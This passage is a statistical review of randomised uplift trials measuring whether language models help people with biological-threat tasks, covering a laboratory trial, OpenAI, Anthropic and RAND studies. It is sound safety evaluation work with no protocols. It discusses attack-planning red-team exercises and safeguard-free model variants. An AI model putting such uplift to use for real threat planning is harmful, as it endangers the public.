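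The same calculation for the AI arm gives 0.365 + 0.095 = 46.1% for the pair of tasks, and multiplying by 85.5% gives 39.4%. Hong and colleagues state 40.4%, perhaps because of a slip or a rounding difference, but the discrepancy hardly affects the plan. They wanted 90% power with a one-sided 5% test, so z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.28. The pass/fail formula in the previous section then gives 73 people per arm with their figure and 79 with the recalculated one, compared with about 75 in their own calculation.

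The predictions for cell culture were reasonable, but controls passed cloning at less than a third of the predicted rate and virus production at just over a quarter of it. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting completion rates of 12% for controls and 27% for participants with AI.

The plan also underestimated how often the same people would succeed at different tasks. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about four people across both arms would have completed both. Nine people, more than twice that number, completed all three core tasks. With so few people, chance could explain some of the gap, but stable differences in skill would have the same effect, as in the earlier example of three tasks in a row.

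Dropouts also reduced power. Hong and colleagues aimed to enrol 160 people to allow for them, but the primary analysis counted anyone who left early as not having completed the core tasks. In such an analysis, extra recruits maintain the sample size, but dropouts still lower both groups' success rates and narrow the gap between them. If the predicted rates had applied only to the 84% who attended enough sessions, and everyone else had failed, the expected gap would have shrunk from 21.6 percentage points to about 18.

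### What the low completion rate did to the trial's power

Using the actual control rate, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and 73% to detect a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. By the pass/fail formula, detecting that increase with 90% power would take about 440 people per arm, nearly six times as many as the trial had.

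Besides the low completion rate, another problem was that the plan relied on a large effect. The predicted rise from 18.8% to 40.4% would have almost tripled the odds of finishing. Even if 18.8% of controls had finished, the trial would have had a little under 60% power to detect a doubling of those odds.

The figure of 440 is rough because it rests on five successes among 76 controls. The 95% interval for the control group's true success rate runs from about 3% to 14%. To detect a doubling of the odds, a trial would need about 230 people per arm at the top of that range and about 960 at the bottom. Hong and colleagues suggest that larger pilots would help researchers predict the control rate, or that longer trials would give more participants time to finish.

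METR (2026) estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. At that rate, a trial with 880 participants would cost about $11 million. The actual cost would be lower because, according to METR, most of the cost is fixed. METR also considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

### Cell culture and the participants who left

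The trial's clearest sign of a benefit from AI was in cell culture, where 68.8% of participants succeeded in the AI arm and 55.3% in the control arm. Whether this difference is statistically significant depends on which participants the analysis includes.

The figures so far come from the full analysis, which includes everyone the researchers randomised. It counts the 25 people who left or missed too many sessions as failing any task they had not passed. Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis, which covers only people who followed the study plan, meaning they attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions or completed all five tasks. This left 64 people in each arm. The cell culture success rates rose to 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, and the P value fell from 0.059 to 0.025.

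In the full analysis, 53 people succeeded with AI and 42 without. In the per-protocol analysis, 51 succeeded with AI and 40 without, so the difference was 11 in both. The result became significant in the second analysis because the researchers removed 21 people who had failed and only four who had succeeded, which left the same difference among fewer people.

Excluding people after randomisation can produce an apparent effect where none exists, because access to AI may influence who stays, leaving arms that are no longer comparable. Suppose an AI system has no effect on success, and 38 of the 76 people in each arm succeed. Twelve people in each arm miss too many sessions and are excluded. In the control arm, they are six people who succeed and six who fail. In the AI arm, all twelve are people who fail, perhaps because bad advice discouraged them from attending. Among those who remain, 32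 of 64 (50%) succeed in the control arm and 38 of 64 (59%) in the AI arm.

The Active Site trial shows no clear sign of this. The researchers excluded 12 controls and 13 people from the AI arm, and two of those in each arm had passed cell culture. But the people excluded from each arm could still differ in other ways, so the per-protocol result depends on assuming they were comparable, which the full analysis does not. The per-protocol analysis also kept anyone who completed all five tasks, so inclusion depended partly on success, although at most nine people could have qualified that way.

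The per-protocol analysis does usefully address how much AI helps people who keep attending. A determined attacker may resemble them more than a student who quits in the second week. Researchers would need nearly everyone to stay in the trial to answer this question without relying on that assumption.

Two other features of the analysis weaken the result. The P values are one-sided, and the usual two-sided values would be about 0.12 for the full analysis and 0.05 for the per-protocol one. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, arguing that each task measures a different skill. If AI had no effect on any of four unrelated tasks, the chance of at least one significant result could be as high as 19%. A standard correction would lower the threshold for each test to 0.0125, which neither cell culture result meets.

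Participants in the AI arm also passed cell culture about six days sooner on average, with an interval of one to eleven days, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. This makes a real benefit more plausible but doesn't independently confirm it, because the same people produced both results on the same task, and an arm where more people succeed will usually also succeed sooner.

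### Pooling the five tasks

The primary outcome reduced each participant's eight weeks of work to a single pass or fail, and only nine people passed. After seeing how little they could learn from this, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, which gave them 765 passes and failures from 153 people.

The model describes each person's chance p of passing a task through the odds, p/(1 − p). It works with the logarithm of the odds, because effects that multiply the odds then become terms that can be added together. For person i and task j, it has the form

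log(p/(1 − p)) = aⱼ + bⱼxᵢ + uᵢ

Here aⱼ is how easy task j is without AI, and bⱼ is the effect of AI on that task. The variable xᵢ is 1 for people in the AI arm and 0 for controls, so the effect applies only to people with AI. The random effect uᵢ raises or lowers person i's chances on every task.

An invented example shows what the random effect does. Suppose an average participant has a 20% chance of passing a task without AI (odds of 0.25), and AI doubles the odds. The average participant's chance with AI is then 33%. A more skilled participant, with odds four times as high, would have a 50% chance without AI and 67% with it. AI doubles the odds for both, but it multiplies the average participant's chance by 1.67 and the skilled participant's by only 1.33. To get one risk ratio for the whole group, the researchers used the model to predict success for every participant and then compared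 the average rates for the two arms.

The model also links the five tasks through partial pooling. It treats their AI effects as draws from a common bell curve, whose centre and width it estimates from the data. This moves each task's estimated effect towards the average for all tasks, and moves it further when the estimate is based on few successes. If the uncertainty in a task's own estimate equals the spread of effects between tasks, the model places the effect halfway between that estimate and the average.

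For the three core tasks together, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site quotes this range in its public summary as its best estimate of uplift for the average novice. The model's estimate is higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 because it draws on the AI arm's better results in four of the five tasks and gives less weight to the few people who completed the whole sequence.

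Hong and colleagues then used the model to predict results for new people on a new task of the same general kind. The predicted ratio was 1.42, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The upper limit matches that of the raw comparison, but the interval is about half as wide on a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios. Halving the width would otherwise take roughly four times as many participants.

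The model also provides some of the best evidence in the trial that participants differed in skill. The researchers compared versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. The version with a random effect for each person scored −309, and the equivalent without one scored −363, where higher is better. Part of this advantage could come from attendance, since people who dropped out failed task after task. But the gap was still 36 points in the per-protocol analysis of 128 people, who attended nearly every session, so they also differed in ways that carried over from one task to another.

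The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than its credible interval suggests, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results and the interval does not account for that choice. Hong and colleagues reduced the risk of picking a favourable analysis by fitting four versions of the model, choosing between them by predictive accuracy and reporting all four. The pooled estimates were similar, although the estimates for individual tasks differed.

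Five tasks are also very few for estimating how much AI's effect varies between tasks, so the result for a "typical" task depends partly on the statistical model's starting assumptions.

Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, so the five tasks do not provide independent evidence. The AI arm's lead in virus production partly results from its lead in cell culture. Among the people who passed cell culture, 14 of 53 in the AI arm (26%) and 9 of 42 controls (21%) went on to produce the virus, a ratio of 1.23, compared with 1.54 among all participants. The pooled model treats the two AI effects as separate, so it counts part of the same advantage twice. Having every participant attempt every segment, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend, would have avoided this problem.

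### How far participants got

Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress. Before the trial, they set a halfway mark for each task that followed micropipetting. More people in the AI arm reached it in cell culture (75% against 64%), molecular cloning (29% against 24%) and RNA quantification (18% against 9%). In virus production, ten people reached it in each arm. None of these differences was significant.

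They then divided the same four tasks into 22 steps and recorded the furthest step that each person reached. At 21 of the 22 steps, more people in the AI arm than in the other arm had got that far. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people did all four tasks. An early lead will therefore tend to persist from step to step. A lead this consistent would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance if the steps were independent, but it is more likely when they are linked in this way.

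To allow for this, the researchers fitted an ordinal model, which uses only the order of the steps and counts each person once per task. For each task, the model gives one odds ratio comparing the odds of getting past any given step in the two arms. The probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks.

The model assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every step of a task, which fits molecular cloning poorly. The AI arm had more people reach each step of that task except the last, where it had fewer, and a single odds ratio hides this reversal.

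The steps recorded for cloning also made progress look better than it was. Hong and colleagues recorded that 56 people in the AI arm requested the correct materials and 12 of them completed the task. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested wrong materials along with the correct ones, then used the wrong ones. Others chose the right materials but the wrong method. Only 29 people had an approach that could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

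Of the 44 people who failed, 27 were using an approach that could not work, and in the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice. A lack of practical skill, which a chatbot may not be able to supply, is therefore not the obvious explanation for the low completion rate. The 41% success rate among the 29 people with the right materials may overstate how often the others would have succeeded with those materials, because the 29 were not a random sample and may have been more capable.

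### Which participants succeeded

Nonverbal reasoning was the only measured trait that clearly predicted success at cell culture. Among controls, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had 1.95 times the odds of success (interval 1.11 to 3.44). That would raise the success rate from the control arm's average of 55% to about 71%.

In the AI arm, the corresponding figure was 1.84, with an interval from 0.94 to 3.62. This is almost the same as the estimate for the arm without AI, and a direct test found no difference between the two (P = 0.90). The result was significant only in the arm without AI, but that does not show that reasoning ability mattered only there. With both arms combined, one standard deviation of reasoning ability multiplied the odds of passing cell culture by 1.91, similar to the effect of access to AI, which multiplied them by about 1.8.

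An imbalance in reasoning ability could therefore have distorted the comparison, but it probably did not. The average score was 115.5 in the control arm and 114.4 in the AI arm, a gap of less than a tenth of a standard deviation. However, only 127 people took the test, and they took it at the end of the study, so it could not be used as a baseline measure or to confirm that the original arms were balanced.

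Prior laboratory experience would have made a poor baseline measure because it had almost no relationship with success at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.02 per standard deviation. This is unsurprising because the trial admitted only novices, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less out of 30 on the experience survey. Previous experience with language models did not predict success either. A reasoning test before randomisation would have been better, although the gain would have been modest. An odds ratio of 1.91 means that reasoning explains only about a tenth of the variation in participants' underlying chances of success.

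In the AI arm, each additional standard deviation in the amount of text exchanged per session multiplied the odds of passing cell culture by 1.39 (interval 0.71 to 2.73). This interval is too wide to support Hong and colleagues' claim that the result counts against a simple link between more use and more success, since it is compatible with heavier use more than doubling the odds. The number of images people uploaded did not predict success either.

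Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Video may teach hands-on technique better than text does, and the control arm's access to it could have narrowed the gap between the arms.

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped some participants more than others, dividing them by reasoning ability, laboratory experience and experience with language models. They found no significant differences, but the trial had little chance of detecting any. When a trial compares the effect of AI in two equal subgroups, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall effect. Even the overall effect on cell culture was not significant, so a difference between subgroups would have had to be very large to be detected. The results are compatible with the odds ratio for the benefit of AI more than halving or more than doubling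 with each standard deviation increase in reasoning ability.

### Laboratory evidence since 2025

The Active Site trial is still the main public evidence on whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, relies on it for laboratory tasks. The UK AI Security Institute has also run its own studies. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports its conclusion that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That alone does not establish uplift, because novices may also succeed without AI. In the Active Site trial, 14 people with AI succeeded at virus production, but so did nine controls.

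The models have changed considerably since mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task, and expect future trials to find more uplift. Active Site plans to repeat its trial, and METR recommends running such trials every six months, regardless of when individual models are released.

Researchers planning a repeat can now use measured control rates instead of guesses from a pilot. METR gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect a future trial might find. If the baseline completion rate were 6.6%, a trial would need about 90 people per arm to detect that uplift with 90% power, slightly more than Active Site had. A repeat of about the same size could therefore detect a large improvement in what novices can do, but would probably miss a doubling of the odds.

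## Randomised trials of written plans and biology questions

A written trial costs far less than eight weeks in a laboratory, because it requires only computers, a few hours or days of each participant's time, and people to grade the work. Written trials have also shown much larger effects of AI than laboratory trials. Groups of ten can be enough to detect such effects, but not to measure them precisely.

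Few developers have published trials of this kind. In July 2025, an index by the Future of Life Institute listed one for Anthropic and none for six other companies, although one of the six, OpenAI, had published a trial of 100 people in January 2024.

### OpenAI's study of 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. In each group, 25 people chosen at random could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 could use only the internet.

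Each participant did five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in random order. Sessions lasted up to five hours, and the typical participant finished in just over three. Experts graded each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which arm it came from. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

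With GPT-4, the experts' mean scores were 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness. The students' were 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these gains was statistically significant by OpenAI's test, and the other three measures showed no clear change. The experts used a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version, so the difference between the two groups' gains can't be attributed to expertise alone.

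The formula for comparing two means gives a trial with 25 people per arm a minimum detectable effect of 0.79 standard deviations at 80% power. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which lower this to 0.70. Analysing experts and students together, with an adjustment for group, would have lowered it further, to about 0.50.

A footnote in OpenAI's report allows an estimate of this effect in points. OpenAI states there that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison tested. This probably refers to the experts' gain of 0.88. With 25 people per arm, a one-sided test needs a difference of about 1.68 standard errors for significance, so the standard error was at most 0.52 points and the standard deviation of the experts' scores at most about 1.9. The minimum detectable effect was therefore no more than about 1.3 points. The experts' gain may have been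 smaller than the study could reliably detect, and the students' gain almost certainly was.

OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. Cost and time limited the number of participants, as did safety, because everyone who takes part in such a study learns something about biological threats.

### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI compared the arms on five measures, for five tasks, in two groups of participants, a total of 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% threshold would be 92%. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and would lower it to 0.1% for 50 tests.

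A significance threshold of 0.1% greatly reduces power. With 25 people per arm, the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.70 to about 1.1 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations, the chance of detecting it would fall from 54% to about 8%.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in February 2024 that the study was deeply worrisome when looked at carefully. Scientists use the correction for multiple comparisons to stop themselves from searching through many outcomes until one supports their theory. The argument against using it here is that a developer testing its own product would usually prefer to find nothing, and a stricter threshold makes that more likely. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes overlap, as they do when the same graders score the same answers for accuracy and completeness.

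OpenAI's researchers acknowledged much of this. They disclosed that the result depended on the correction, and wrote that most statistical methods are designed to prevent false positives, whereas missing a real danger could do much more harm. Despite the lack of statistical significance, they also concluded that the unrestricted model may help experts find information about biological threats.

There is also a good argument for the correction. Total accuracy is a natural main outcome, but choosing it after seeing that it would pass is what the correction is meant to prevent. Researchers can avoid the problem by naming one primary outcome before the trial, as Hong and colleagues did.

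If the standard deviation was 1.9 points, the 95% interval for the experts' gain runs from about −0.2 to 1.9 points. With or without the correction, the data are compatible with both no benefit and a gain of nearly two points out of ten.

OpenAI also counted how many answers scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern. More participants with GPT-4 reached this score on almost every task, but again no difference was significant. This pass/fail comparison had even less power than the comparison of means. Stricter cut-offs were not useful because hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 on four of the five tasks.

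### Anthropic's trials of attack planning

Anthropic reports its trials in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic ran two trials in which people had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One trial used Anthropic employees and the other used people recruited through Sepal, a contractor. In May 2025, Anthropic reported a similar trial of Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, with 8 to 10 people per group. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans in all three trials.

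| Model and participants | Internet only | With the model | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal recruits | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, contractors | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, contractors | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic compared these ratios with two thresholds from its threat analysis. A ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out a dangerous level of help. Partly for this reason, it released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

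In the two trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores varied more than twice as much with the model as without it. One employee scored 91%, while the group averaged 57%. Differences in skill at using the model may explain the wider spread, though the Opus 4 trial does not show the same pattern.

The ratios also depend on how the graders award points. Deloitte later revised its rubric, and the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. A ratio can fall even if every participant gains the same number of points. If a new rubric gave everyone in the Opus 4 trial ten extra points for easy steps, the means would be 73% and 35%. The difference would still be 38 points, but the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 2.1.

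### The interval around a ratio of means

Anthropic published no confidence interval for the ratio of 2.53, but the other figures allow a rough calculation. The system card does not define the "±". If it means the standard deviation and each group had nine people, the standard error of each mean is 13/√9, or about 4.3 points.

The control group's true mean could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 34%. Dividing Opus 4's 63% by these values gives ratios of 3.9 and 1.9. The interval is lopsided because the uncertain control mean is the denominator. A control mean nine points below the estimate raises the ratio by 1.4, while one nine points above lowers it by only 0.7.

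Opus 4's mean is uncertain as well. Fieller's method, a standard way to allow for both errors, considers every possible true ratio R. If R is correct, the AI group's mean minus R times the control group's mean should differ from zero only by chance. The standard error of that quantity is 4.3 × √(1 + R²), so the 95% interval contains every R for which

|63 − 25R| ≤ 2.12 × 4.3 × √(1 + R²)

The multiplier is 2.12 instead of 1.96 because the groups are small. The ratios that satisfy this condition run from about 1.8 to 4.1.

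Other readings of the "±" give wider intervals. If it is the margin of a 95% confidence interval for each mean, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 5. If it is the standard error, the interval has no upper limit, because the control group's true mean could be close to zero.

On the first reading, the trial leaves little doubt that Opus 4 helped. The difference was 38 points (95% interval 25 to 51), or almost three standard deviations. But Anthropic wanted to know whether the ratio was above or below 2.8, and the interval includes values on both sides. If the true ratio were 2.53, a trial would need about 190 people per group to show with 80% power that it was below 2.8.

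The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives an interval from about 1.2 to 2.7, with the upper end just below the threshold. This supports Anthropic's decision to treat the two models differently, although both had ratios under 2.8. But the two results are not independent, because they share a control group of eight to ten people. If those people happened to be unusually weak, both ratios are too high.

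### Virology protocols written by specialists

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported a harder trial in which people with doctoral-level expertise wrote a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Deloitte's rubric listed 18 critical failures, each likely to make the protocol unworkable. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would treat the result as an important signal if participants with the model had a mean score more than twice the control group's or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures.

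The table also gives results for two earlier models. The control scores are those implied by the published means and ratios.

| Model | Mean score with the model | Implied control score | Ratio | Critical failures with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 30.5% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 27.4% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 33.9% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

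The ratio for Opus 4.5 fell just below the threshold of 2. The trial had 10 people with the model and 11 controls. If one control participant had scored about six percentage points lower, the ratio would have passed 2. Assuming scores varied about as much as in the Opus 4 planning trial, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.5 to 2.7.

The choice of control group also matters. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the later control group scored higher. Anthropic correctly compared each model with the controls from its own trial. Using the earlier controls for Opus 4.5 would have given a ratio of 2.4.

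In April 2026, Anthropic reported a further trial for Claude Mythos Preview. It had 28 participants, of whom six had the internet alone, ten had Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 had Mythos Preview. Anthropic also graded five protocols that Mythos Preview produced without a human partner, which brought the total to 33 submissions.

Protocols written with Mythos Preview had an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic describes the Mythos Preview protocols as significantly better than the control group's. The mean scores were reportedly 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.7. With only six controls and a standard deviation of 0.13, the confidence interval for this ratio would run from about 1.3 to 2.5.

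By this time Anthropic had stopped using a ratio as its benchmark for the trial and would instead consider the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The group with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which was far above this threshold but would have met the earlier benchmark of 4.5. Anthropic had warned in the Opus 4.5 card that its thresholds were very conservative and might change, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol.

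Using an absolute benchmark avoids the instability of dividing by a small group's mean. However, it does not measure uplift, because sufficiently skilled specialists could meet the benchmark without AI. Researchers still need the control arm to show how much of the performance came from the model.

Comparisons between models are uncertain too. Participants with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than those with the older Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 according to the later card. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the Opus 4.5 group also had an extra day to use its 16 working hours. With only ten people in each group, a few strong participants could also account for the difference.

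### Novices and eight sets of biology questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) tested whether novices answer difficult biology questions better with several leading models of 2025 than with the internet alone. It found that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%.

These figures agree only if 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is how the paper labels the interval. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 0.053, and multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. If novices were 4.16 times as accurate, they would have reached 21%. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.5. With a baseline accuracy of 40%, the same odds ratio would give an accuracy ratio of only 1.8.

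The ranking of results also depends on whether gains are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Scores rose from 5.1% to 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, and from 10.4% to 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The gain on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test was larger in percentage points (31 against 23) but smaller as a ratio (4.0 against 5.4).

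#### Many answers from ten people

The study had 57 participants, who did very different amounts of work. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, answered the six written question sets over two months, switching between working with and without AI from one question to the next. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on the two sets of coding tasks, and each typically did one task, either with or without AI.

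The written sets contained 206 questions, and most were answered by two people each. The ten participants gave nearly 400 answers in total, or about 39 each. The precision of the overall result therefore depends heavily on how the analysis treats multiple answers from the same person.

The models used to analyse how people wrote and worked allow for repeated answers by including a random effect for each participant and another for each question. Some also let the effect of AI vary from person to person. The paper doesn't describe a model for the odds ratio of 4.16 and says only that the accuracy figures adjust for variability, so it is unclear whether the interval for that ratio allows for repeated answers.

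Stable differences in skill are less of a problem here than in a parallel-group trial, because each of the ten people worked in both conditions. But people may also differ in how much AI helps them, and ten people provide only ten independent measurements of that, however many questions they answer.

The reported interval implies a standard error of 0.245 on a logarithmic scale. Suppose this interval ignores differences in how much people benefit, and that a person one standard deviation above average gets twice the typical improvement in odds. With ten people, these differences would add a standard error of roughly 0.22. The combined standard error would be 0.33, which would widen the interval to about 2.2 to 7.9. The size of the benefit would be less certain, but there would still clearly be a benefit.

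Some of the study's other percentages probably count people more than once. The paper reports, for example, that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. The percentages for the AI condition are all fractions of 77, and those for the control condition are fractions of 68. The study had only 57 participants, so neither number can be a count of separate people. Each person may have been counted once per question set, in which case a few people could account for much of each percentage.

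Other features of the design could have affected the comparison. The ten people alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of being assigned at random, and they were paid by the hour without a bonus for correct answers. Participants could stop when they felt they were making no progress, so those without AI may have given up sooner. A few people found some of the questions online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers for one set early. None of these problems obviously explains gains as large as those on the two virology tests.

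#### The task without a gain

Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology design task that took up to 13 hours, on which participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without it. That difference was not significant.

All participants received the scientific paper containing the main method, so they did not have to find it. The researchers think this made the task more about reading than searching for information, which left less for AI to add. They also accidentally left one required part out of the instructions and adjusted the grading to allow for it.

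Only about 15 people did this task, or seven or eight per condition. A comparison of that size has 80% power only for effects of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. A moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected, so the result provides little evidence that AI gives no help on long design tasks.

One of the three tasks in the other coding set had a clear floor effect, with nobody in either condition scoring any points. On another, scores rose from 16.7% to 77.8%, the largest gain in the study.

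### Why written trials detect effects more easily

If the Opus 4 planning trial had a standard deviation of 13 points, a new trial would need about four people per arm to detect the same difference with 80% power. For the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, about 28 independent answers per arm would be enough. Detecting a doubling of the odds with 90% power in the Active Site trial would have taken about 440 people per arm.

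The main reason is the size of the effect. Participants in a written trial have to produce text, which the model can write for them. In the novice study, about 80% of the records from the AI condition included a request for a direct answer. On the study's LAB-Bench questions about practical biology research, novices with AI scored 42.2%, while the best model alone scored 60.5%. A participant who copied that model's answers would probably have scored higher.

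If everyone submits much the same answer from the same model, their own knowledge of biology matters less and scores in the AI arm become more alike. The wide spread of scores with Claude 3.7 Sonnet suggests that AI can instead increase differences between participants when they have to turn many answers into a long plan.

Testing each participant on several tasks also increases statistical power. OpenAI's participants completed five tasks in an afternoon, and the novices answered dozens of questions in two months, whereas participants in the Active Site trial had eight weeks for five tasks. Graders can give partial credit for a written plan, which reduces floor effects.

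The advantage may shrink as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly reached top scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this field. Once participants with AI answer nearly everything correctly, a trial can show that they beat the control arm but cannot distinguish a better model from a worse one.

### What a written score leaves out

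A good average score does not mean that a plan would work. Everyone in the Opus 4 trial made at least one critical failure, including those who scored well above the mean. In the Mythos Preview trial, the best protocol written by a participant had two critical failures. With 18 possible failures and an average of 4.3 per protocol, fewer than 1% of protocols would have none if failures occurred independently. The true share could be higher, because people who avoid one failure are probably more likely to avoid others, but we cannot estimate it from the mean alone.

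The score also doesn't measure whether people know when they are wrong. In the novice study, participants who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. In a real project, someone with a wrong answer and no grader might lose weeks before discovering the mistake. Participants who used unsuitable materials in the Active Site trial's cloning task had this problem.

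Written work can also improve in ways that have little to do with ability. Answers in the novice study were about 38 words longer with AI. OpenAI noted that the gain in completeness it measured might reflect how much people wrote down, because people searching the internet may find details without recording them. Graders who do not know which arm an answer came from may still recognise a model's style.

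Anthropic lists practical skill, access to materials and persistence as factors that its planning trials do not measure. Written and laboratory results differ. Novices with leading models from 2025 had about four times the odds of answering a biology question correctly. In the Active Site laboratory trial, which used models of the same generation, the pooled estimate was a success rate about 1.4 times that of the control arm, and the interval included the possibility of no benefit.

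## Red-team exercises

The name "red teaming" covers two kinds of exercise. One is the attack-planning exercise described earlier, in which experts grade plans that participants write with or without a model. If it has a control arm, the usual power calculations apply. The other is a probing exercise, in which participants try to make the model produce harmful or false output and the organisers count the problems found. Probing is a search, so the main statistical risk is that a flaw exists but nobody in the group can find it.

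### RAND's attack-planning study

The best-known attack-planning exercise took place in 2023 at RAND, an American research organisation. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports whether the language models available in summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack.

The researchers wrote four fictional scenarios and gave each one to three teams of three people. One team could use only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two unnamed language models, A or B. The researchers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models well. Each team had seven weeks to write a single plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

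Four biology experts and four security experts judged the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores, discussed their disagreements and then gave final scores. A plan's viability score is the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of its biological and operational scores. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, but one that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, because an attack needs both parts to work.

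| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the four teams without one (P = 0.64). Neither model made a significant difference by itself. Mouton and colleagues concluded that these models could not usefully assist in planning such an attack. In the chat logs and debriefings, model A refused many questions and teams with model B lost time checking its answers, both of which help explain the result.

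### Twelve teams, not 36 people

The researchers assigned whole teams to a condition, and each team produced one plan with one score. The sample size is therefore 12, although 36 people took part. Teammates make decisions together, so one mistake affects all three. One team in scenario 3, for example, based the operational half of its plan on mistaken biological assumptions. If the 36 people had written separate plans, as participants did in Anthropic's trials, there would have been 36 independent scores.

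Having eight judges does not enlarge the sample either. It makes each plan's score more precise but gives no information about how other teams would have done.

The scores in the table give a standard error of about 0.46 points for the 0.22-point difference. The 95% confidence interval, which extends 2.2 standard errors on each side in a sample this small, runs from −1.2 to +0.8. The data are compatible with the models raising viability by 0.8 points, almost a quarter of the control arm's average, or lowering it by more than a point.

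Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 points. That figure is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been significant (2.2 × 0.46). If the true difference were that large, the observed difference would be smaller about half the time, so the power would be about 50%. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 points, or 1.7 if we assume scores are equally spread out in both arms.

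The study's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger is too optimistic. With 120 teams, the power would be about one in three. For 80% power, the study would need about 400 teams, or 1,200 people.

The table below shows the smallest difference that studies with other numbers of teams could detect with 80% power. It assumes arms of equal size and a standard deviation of 0.89 points, the spread among RAND's teams within each arm.

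| Teams per arm | People in total | Smallest detectable effect (d) | In points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 1.80 | 1.6 |
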